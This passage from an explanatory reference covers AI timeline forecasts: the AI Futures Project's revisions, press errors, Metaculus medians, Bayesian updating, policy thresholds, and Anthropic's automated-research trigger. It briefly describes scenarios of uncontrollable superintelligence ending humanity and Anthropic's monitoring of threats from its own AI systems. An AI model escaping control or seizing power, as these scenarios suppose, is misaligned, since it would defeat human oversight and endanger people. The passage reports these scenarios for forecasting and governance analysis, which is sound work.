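Kokotajlo became more confident because this method, the time horizon method and one based on company revenue all gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would have been.

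On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

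The headline date moved from mid-2028 in April to 2027 in November, but readers who compare only the headlines may miss that the November milestone is harder to reach. For the same milestone, Kokotajlo's date moved about one year earlier and Lifland's about three years earlier.

### How the press reported the changes

In January 2026, several newspapers presented the new model's forecast as a postponed disaster. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delayed "doom timeline", with the arrival of superintelligence moved from 2027 to 2034.

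The AI Futures Project objected that 2027 had been its most likely year, while the new dates came from a single run of the model with every input set to its median. Comparing the two can make a forecast look delayed when it hasn't changed. For example, the invented forecast in the first section of this reference has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2029. If its author quoted the mode one year and the median the next, a reporter would see a two-year delay.

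The newspapers also wrongly attributed the default results on the project's website to Kokotajlo. Those results used Lifland's inputs, and Kokotajlo expected AI to advance sooner. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, so the newspapers were right to report a change. The project admitted that the comparison was tricky because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode.

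The Independent gave readers the information they needed by quoting Kokotajlo, who said that his group's dates had already been later than 2027 when the scenario was published and were now "a bit longer still". It also reported that the new model gave no date for AI dominating humanity, which could wrongly suggest that the group had dropped a prediction. The model only calculates when AI reaches certain abilities. Human extinction came from one of the scenario's two endings, and the scenario's text hadn't changed.

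Ten months later, a similar confusion produced an error in the other direction. The summary line of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, said that the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved forward by five months. The forecast had moved by much more. As the article explained further down, five months was how far the AI-driven acceleration seemed to be ahead of AI 2027.

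### What moved on Metaculus

The combined forecast on Metaculus moved later while the project's dates were moving earlier in the first half of 2026. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks about a less demanding milestone than the site's question about the first general AI system. The medians on three dates were:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
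|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The passage of time could explain the first move, even though it looks like growing doubt about AI. In August 2025, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Once January had passed without it, the first 25% was ruled out. The new median would be the date that divides the remaining 75% in half, which is the old forecast's 62.5% point. That date lies between April 2027 and June 2030, probably in 2028. A forecaster who had learned only that the system hadn't arrived yet would therefore have moved their median from 2027 to 2028, as Metaculus did.

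Waiting can't explain the October figure, because the system's forecast date came more than nine months closer while four more months passed without it. METR's assessment of Anthropic can't explain it either, because METR published that ten days later. The median combines about 1,800 people's forecasts, with no agreed reason for the change, whereas the AI Futures Project's authors each explain their own changes.

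The lower quartile of the October forecast is 23 September 2026, so Metaculus was showing a 25% chance that the event had happened by a date already in the past. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system qualified, or they may have made their forecasts earlier and not updated them. Either possibility makes small movements in the median hard to interpret.

### How far a surprise should move a forecast

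Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress is fast and a 70% chance that it is slow. She then sees evidence that had a 30% chance of appearing if progress is fast and a 3% chance if it is slow. Beforehand, the chance that progress was fast and the evidence would appear was 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The chance that progress was slow and the evidence would appear was 0.7 × 0.03, or 2.1%. Now that the evidence has appeared, only those two possibilities remain, so she should raise her probability of fast progress to 9/11.1, or about 81%. This is a *Bayesian update*, which weights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence.

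The evidence matters, as a signpost does, because it was ten times as likely on one view as on the other. Some evidence about AI is nearly useless by this standard. Staff at AI companies often say that automated research is coming soon, but many might say so whichever view is correct. Kokotajlo and colleagues give these statements a little weight because silence from staff would have been a good reason to expect a later date.

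The official should also consider whether the evidence could be wrong. Suppose investigators report faster progress, and there is an 8% chance they would have done so even if progress hadn't sped up. The chance of seeing the report is then 35.6% on the fast view and 10.8% on the slow one, so her probability for the fast view should be 59% instead of 81%. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic warrants this kind of allowance.

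In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi criticized the large revisions that followed METR's report, complaining that many people were making changes they should have made months earlier. He changed his own view only slightly and thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50%. He pointed out that six weeks before the report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document accompanying one of its models.

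That is a fair criticism of anyone who ignored Anthropic's estimate, but a big revision doesn't by itself show an earlier mistake. The official had given the evidence an 11% chance of appearing. If it hadn't appeared, she should have lowered her probability for the fast view from 30% to about 24%. An 11% chance of rising to 81% and an 89% chance of falling to 24% average out to about 30%, where she started. She was right to expect a small decrease and to make a large increase when the unlikely evidence appeared.

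### When to replace the model

Even in Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive one, the speed-up that the authors inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance. A forecaster can respond to such a surprise by changing the model's inputs, as the project mostly did in April, or by replacing the model, as it did the previous December.

In November, Lifland and colleagues first kept the model and discarded the simulated histories that didn't match METR's finding. This is also a Bayesian update, because it keeps only the simulations that predicted the evidence. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining simulations was February 2027. Most of these simulations had sped up very abruptly, so the date moved later when the researchers also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

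This method's weakness is that it assumes the model is sound. If fewer than 4% of the simulations remain, the answer comes from combinations of inputs that the authors had thought unlikely. Someone who makes many forecasts should expect about one 4% surprise in every 25, so a single one isn't much evidence of a fault. But the speed-up from AI is one of this model's central outputs, so a surprise there is more of a concern.

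Suppose Lifland and colleagues had given a 10% chance that their model was missing something important, and a 25% chance of a speed-up this large if it was. If the model was sound, the chance of the speed-up was the 4% it had given. There was then a 2.5% chance that the model was missing something and the speed-up occurred, and a 3.6% chance that the model was sound and the speed-up occurred. Seeing the speed-up therefore raises the probability that the model is missing something from 10% to 41%. That is high enough to justify searching for a fault but too low to justify throwing the model away. Lifland and colleagues did search, among both the inputs and the structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

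Forecasters clearly need a new model when no plausible inputs to the old one can fit both the surprising result and the older data. AI's time horizon may be such a case. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, writes that he had expected the time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it was one-half to one-third as long as on METR's. The horizon therefore differs at least 40-fold between the two kinds of work. A model that gives AI a single time horizon can't represent that difference, whatever doubling time it uses.

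### Telling an update from a moved goalpost

People accuse forecasters of moving the goalposts when they change the standard after seeing the result. Forecasters who are learning from evidence also revise their forecasts, so critics need ways to tell learning from moving the goalposts. The same tests should apply to people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress.

Forecasters who name their signposts in advance can't decide later that only the measures they got right were important. In January 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project invited people to predict that year's benchmark scores, revenues, speed-ups from AI and public opinion.

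Forecasters who expect slow progress can use signposts too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI is much worse at real work than benchmarks suggest. His main evidence is data from inside OpenAI and Google. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would imply. This is a good signpost because others can check it as companies release more data. For it to test his view, Naam would have to say how much growth would change his mind and keep using the measure if growth speeds up. His evidence includes little from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, so its finding and Naam's could both be correct.

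Older and newer forecasts are harder to compare when their definitions or assumptions change. The AI Futures Project has announced two such changes. It replaced its original "superhuman coder" milestone with the slightly easier Automated Coder. In August 2026 it also made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible, after finding that its forecasters had treated possible slowdowns differently. Its graph of Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts also combines different milestones, including an estimate made in 2020 for a "point of no return" and one made in 2023 for automating 99% of remote jobs.

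When AI passes a test, a sceptic may be tempted to change the definition of success. Someone who said in 2022 that a gold medal in mathematics would show real reasoning might say after 2025 that contest problems are too narrow. That may be correct, but the sceptic should first record the old prediction as a miss. The AI Futures Project faced the same temptation in August over its forecast of how important the public would consider AI, which was its largest error in that grading. The group wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey but still reported the error.

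The project has published its authors' old median forecasts from as early as 2018, in many cases with the original statements. Some of the early medians are reconstructions. For example, in 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the project later guessed that this implied a median of around 2070. Even a rough record of dated forecasts is better than years of calling AI overhyped without giving a date.

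A forecaster's revisions should go in both directions over time, because if she can predict the direction of her next revision, she should make it now. Kokotajlo's dates pass this test, since they moved later through 2025 and earlier in 2026. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. He had assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards early dates, and he may have been too slow to change his mind about that. After that his dates moved later, then earlier again. A sceptic whose dates come closer every year, but who always expects progress to slow from now on, has the same problem Lifland had before 2025.

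The November forecast could still lead to a dispute over whether it was wrong. If there is no Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2027, the forecasters could say that a pause at one company was a substantial slowdown. They could settle this in advance by saying how many months of paused training, at how many companies, would count. Someone who expects the milestone decades later could say now what would change their mind by then end of 2027, such as a leading company replacing most of its research staff with AI.

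## Using scenarios and forecasts in policy decisions

Governments have to decide what to do about advanced AI while forecasters are still revising their dates. Some of those decisions depend on whose date is right, but many don't. To tell which, an official can first work out how likely the forecast event would have to be for acting to be worthwhile.

### When a disputed date matters

Suppose a government could protect its power grid against attacks by AI systems that don't exist yet. The work would take two years and cost $1 billion. If the AI systems exist by the time the work ends, the protection averts a loss of $20 billion. If they don't, the money is wasted. If *p* is the probability that they exist by then, the expected benefit is $20 billion × *p*, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 5%.

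One forecaster gives the AI systems a 30% chance within two years and another gives them 12%. Both numbers are well above 5%, so the government can adopt the first measure without deciding which forecast is right. A second measure, against a different attack by the same AI systems, also averts a loss of 20 but costs 4, so its threshold is 20%. Its expected benefit is 6 on the first forecast and 2.4 on the second, so whether to adopt it depends on which forecast the government believes.

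Officials can use the same arithmetic to work out what a better forecast is worth. If they trust the two forecasters equally, they can use the average, 21%. The second measure then has an expected benefit of 4.2 and a net gain of 0.2, so they should go ahead, but only by a small margin. If more research could show which forecaster was right, they would go ahead in half the cases, for a net gain of 2, and spend and gain nothing in the other half. Their average gain would rise from 0.2 to 1, so the research is worth up to 0.8. It is worth nothing for the first measure, since they would start work whichever forecaster was right.

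The costs and benefits may be as uncertain as the forecasts. If the grid protection has only a 50% chance of working, its threshold doubles to 10%, which is close to the lower forecast. Sarma and colleagues list costs of preparing too early that officials easily overlook, such as rules that big companies can afford and start-ups can't, or research that nobody attempts. If such costs raised the total cost of the protection from 1 to 3, the threshold would be 15% even if the protection were certain to work, and the two forecasts would fall on opposite sides of it.

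Very large losses make the calculation hard to use. If the loss is 100,000, a measure costing 1 is worth taking when the probability of the loss is only 0.001%, and people can imagine a disaster that likely to justify almost any measure. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to the common argument that governments should prepare for early AGI because being caught unprepared would be much worse than wasting money. The objection is a good one when that argument is used without a forecast, but it is weak when the forecasts are 12% and 30%.

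Officials may not need a forecast if they can act quickly. A government that could retrain workers within weeks could wait for unemployment to rise before acting. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach for economic policy, which they think should respond to observed job losses and wages. They want security measures to respond earlier, when an AI system first shows a dangerous ability, and support for research to continue whatever anyone forecasts. But they point out that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation to set up, so even economic policy requires looking ahead.

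### Preparing for several futures at once

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" that help officials decide which futures to plan for, instead of choosing a year for AGI and arranging policy around it. Their model is military planning, where officers prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it could happen and would have huge consequences.

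This is good advice for contingency plans, which are cheap. A few officials can write a plan for the theft of an advanced AI model in a few months, so the plan is worth writing even if such a theft is very unlikely. The advice is less useful for expensive measures because, as Scoblic and Tetlock argued, no government can afford to prepare for every scenario.

Exercises let officials try out their plans. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play senior American officials during a crisis involving advanced AI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day exercise in Ottawa in March 2025. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

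The organisers built five scenarios for 2030 from three uncertainties: how fast AI capabilities grow, whether people can control the systems, and how many developers are near the frontier.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their part in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
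| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | The end of humanity | Cooperate internationally to stop anyone building one |

A planner can use a table like this to look for measures that help in more than one future. International cooperation appears three times, each time for a different purpose. A working channel for talks between governments would help with all three purposes, so it is a safer choice than a treaty written for one of them. Cyber defences appear only under AI Stall, but they belong in all five rows because attackers would have better AI in every other scenario.

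The organisers picked scenarios to illustrate neglected risks, so the fact that four of the five are more alarming than the present isn't evidence about the future. They also relied on forecasts more than the format suggests. They called a stall unlikely at current rates of progress. Their main recommendation is that governments prepare now for AGI or superintelligence within five years. It rests on a rough judgement of probability, based on the pace of progress, the money going into AI and the stated views of experts. Critics could examine that judgement more easily if it included a number.

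The missing number matters more for some recommendations than for others. Participants suggested making digital systems harder to attack, which is worth doing under almost any forecast. They also suggested preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Because that would be enormously difficult and would delay whatever good AGI could do, a government would need a much stronger reason to attempt it than 30 people's judgment that a scenario was worth discussing.

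### Commitments that wait for an event

People who disagree about when something will happen may still agree on what to do if it does. They can agree on a *trigger*, an observable condition that, once met, sets off an action agreed beforehand. Holden Karnofsky, a longtime writer and grantmaker on AI risk, proposed *if-then commitments* of this kind in 2024. In one of his examples, if an AI model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get that help, and must delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Somebody who expects such a model next year and somebody who thinks it will never exist can both sign this commitment, because the second person thinks it will never take effect.

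A trigger doesn't need a date, but setting it still requires a forecast of the pace of progress. Suppose engineers take eight months to build the safeguards, and AI capability doubles every four months. Capability will double twice while they work, so the trigger has to be at a quarter of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every eight months, half the dangerous level is early enough. Forecasters who disagree about the pace will therefore disagree about the trigger, but in this example they differ by a factor of two in the capability level instead of by a year in the date.

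Sarma and colleagues give mixed advice about triggers. They recommend, for example, that planners who expect slow progress reconsider once AI systems can complete several-week software projects by themselves, or once more than half of AI research is substantially automated. But in a later chapter they warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and none of these results alone changed policy dramatically.

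The two passages are consistent if a trigger only obliges officials to reassess their plans. That is a weak obligation, though, and people make commitments in advance partly so that they can't talk themselves out of acting later. But if the response is automatic, the trigger's wording may not fit what happens. For example, the Redwood Research forecaster estimates that AI systems can already do software tasks lasting weeks, but only if the results are easy to check, so it isn't clear whether they have met the first trigger.

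### What happened at Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic built its safety policy around triggers, and in November 2026 it decided that it had met one of them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes how Anthropic originally defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time. According to GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

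Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Karnofsky argued for the change. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that he now considers the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

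Semafor's quotation shows a weakness in if-then commitments. A company gives up little by signing one while the trigger seems far off. Once the trigger is close, a company that keeps its commitment could lose its position in the market to rivals that haven't signed. A law that bound every company would remove most of that pressure, at least within one country.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

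Anthropic had already had to clarify the second condition, which in February referred to compressing two years of progress into one. It acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Given Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work, a trigger based on their productivity would have gone off much earlier than one based on capabilities. The current policy uses progress in capabilities.

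Even with clearer wording, people inside and outside the company couldn't agree on whether Anthropic had met the threshold:

| Date in 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it |
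| 6 November | Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, meets it, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

METR's view was less firm than the table suggests. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

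The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, so they can't establish whether the true figure is above 2. Anthropic could have decided in advance to act once the chance that the pace had doubled reached a set level. If missing a real doubling were about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a chance of about 5% would be enough, and Anthropic would probably have acted by the summer.

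Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this. As Zinner points out, the research behind a model is over by the time benchmarks show faster progress, so a company that waits for the benchmarks will act late. But the trigger then depends on a forecast that outsiders can't check. Anthropic didn't tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions kept METR from discussing forecasts of future models.

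The policy's plans for this stage include recording critical development work and using AI to search the records for security threats from both staff and AI systems. They also include ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether models are aligned. On 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. A few days earlier, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish had promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

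Anthropic announced two more concrete steps on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues.

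The threshold probably didn't cause the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, two weeks before the determination, had already mentioned postponing the training of a new model by more than a month. The waiting period came after the determination, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's actions as voluntary first steps towards the legislation it proposes, not as something the policy required.

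The blog post's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can check either step. Outsiders never saw the original training date, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators to work inside the company, and they could in principle check both.

This is a discouraging first test of if-then commitments about automated research. Anthropic and METR took months to work out whether the condition had been met, and by then the agreed response no longer included a pause. The threshold may still have been useful, because it gave METR something definite to check and led Anthropic to tell investors that its research was speeding up.

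### Asking for both forms

The European Union already asks AI companies for both scenarios and dated forecasts. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to write scenarios for each serious risk they identify, such as large cyberattacks or a loss of control over AI. They also agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

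A regulator can use a scenario to see how a model might cause harm, and a dated forecast to see how long there is to prevent it. Companies have a reason to forecast late dates, since an early date invites scrutiny. The regulator could discourage this by keeping their forecasts and scoring them once the models arrive.

Scoblic and Tetlock propose using forecasts to find out which scenario is coming about. Planners write a set of scenarios and choose signposts for each, then ask forecasters how likely each signpost is. Planners can then get a warning before any signpost has occurred.

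Suppose planners think there is a 30% chance that AI progress will be fast. They choose a signpost that has an 80% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. These numbers imply that the signpost has a 31% chance overall (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1). If good forecasters put it at 55%, the planners' numbers can't all be right. If the planners still believe the 80% and the 10%, they have to raise the chance of fast progress to about 64%, because 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.1 is about 0.55. They might instead decide that the signpost was a poor one because it could easily happen in a slow future too.

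RAND and Metaculus have turned this idea into a procedure called *integrated strategic forecasting*. Its five steps could help a government decide whether to set up a public laboratory for testing AI models:

1. *Scoping.* Officials and analysts agree on the decision, the period it covers and who has a stake in it.
2. *Decomposition.* They write scenarios and break them down into drivers, such as how much research AI systems do, and then into observable signals, such as a company cutting its research staff. They turn the signals into forecasting questions with resolution criteria.
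3. *Mapping.* They arrange the questions by driver and signal, and decide which matter most.
4. *Reintegration.* They feed the forecasters' probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios, and re-examine any scenario whose assumptions a surprising result contradicts.
5. *Repetition.* They brief the people making the decision and start again in time for the next round of planning.

The second step includes filtering questions by the value of information, which was 0.8 in the example of the two measures. If the government would build the laboratory whether or not AI companies' shares fell, a question about share prices isn't worth a forecaster's time. RAND and Metaculus call the approach exploratory, so officials should treat it as a sensible procedure that nobody has yet shown to improve decisions.

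A government needs conditional forecasts to learn what its own policy would change. Amodei's proposed legislation is a good subject for them. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and ways to control the overall pace of AI development. For the limit on self-improvement, he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's own 14 days.

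Suppose a company starts using a new model for research every 120 days. A rule requiring it to wait 14 days before using each new model would lengthen that cycle by at most 12%, a 60-day wait by at most 50% and a 90-day wait by at most 75%. The effect on research would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Forecasters could estimate the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 with and without a 60-day rule. If they gave 50% with the rule and 60% without it, legislators could weigh a reduction of ten percentage points against the rule's cost.

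As with any conditional forecast of a policy, the gap between the two forecasts can mislead if Congress is more likely to pass the rule when AI progress looks alarming. The organisers can reduce this problem by asking forecasters to assume the same evidence about AI up to the day of the vote, whether or not the rule passes.

### Objections to acting on speculation

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but neither method works for extinction by AI. That leaves forecasters' personal judgement, which nobody can test on such rare events, so a government can't tell whether 1% is a better estimate than 0.01%.

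Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on someone's intuition is not such a reason. Their paper "AI as Normal Technology" instead recommends resilience, through measures such as better defences and incident reporting, which would help against many kinds of harm.

They are right about extinction estimates, and very large losses make the problem worse, because a measure can look worthwhile at a probability of 0.01% and worthless at 0.0001%. The objection is weaker against forecasts of nearer events that people can check, such as AI taking over most of a company's research. Forecasters can build a record on related questions, even if their record on AI has been poor so far.

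A government that favors resilience still has to decide how much to spend on it, and that decision depends on probabilities. Many resilience measures cost little and are justified even when the probability of harm is low, so people with very different forecasts can support them. But if the government turns down the measure costing 4, it is acting as though the chance of the attack were below 20%, even if nobody writes that number down. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to restrict other people. That seems fair for a ban on publishing AI models, but not for spending on the government's own computers.

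The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a different objection in a 2007 article on the ethics of nanotechnology. He described arguments that begin with an "if" about a possible technology and continue with a "then", a consequence that needs attention now. People come to treat the "if" as a fact, and the imagined future takes attention away from present problems. With AI, someone might argue that if AI systems automate research in 2027, governments must put soldiers around data centres today. Officials planning that deployment may forget that the automation was only an assumption.

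Karnofsky's commitments also have an "if" and a "then", but they mostly avoid Nordmann's objection because no one acts until the condition is met. Measures that take years to prepare are still open to it, because the government has to spend money while the "if" is uncertain. Officials can at least state the probability alongside the plan. A budget request that reads "worth funding if the chance exceeds 5%; current estimates are 12% and 30%" reminds readers that the event may not happen and shows which new evidence should end the funding.

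### When a forecast changes the outcome

Forecasts can affect the events they describe. The best-known example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sarma and colleagues, citing a 2004 dissertation, quote Moore as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. The American semiconductor industry used the law as a baseline in its technology roadmaps, which helped firms and governments coordinate their plans.

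A forecast that AGI will arrive early could attract money and researchers, which may bring it sooner, while a late forecast may make governments complacent. Investors also respond to measurements and rivals' products, so it is hard to tell how much investment is due to forecasts. Agreement between forecasters and investors is weaker evidence than it looks, since each group may be relying on the other.

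A scenario can have political effects that its authors didn't want. US Vice-President JD Vance said in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. OpenBrain's leaders reason the same way in the scenario's race ending. Vance may not have got this worry from the scenario, since it was common in Washington before AI 2027 came out. But his answer shows that a politician can read a warning about racing and still see the race as the main problem.

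AI 2027 also entered official planning through citations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite it as an example of a scenario study, alongside work by the OECD and others. An official who reads the same story in several reports may mistake the repetition for independent support when the reports share one source. The AI Futures Project has since been more open about trying to persuade. AI 2040 is explicitly a recommendation, so readers know to ask what its authors want.

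A warning that works can make the forecaster look wrong, and in some cases no forecast she could publish would be correct. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts, and that the government acts only if the published forecast is above 20%. If the forecaster publishes a number above 20%, the government acts and the true chance is 10%. If she publishes 20% or less, the government does nothing and the true chance is 30%.

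She can solve this by publishing both conditional forecasts, 30% without action and 10% with it. Both remain correct whatever the government decides.
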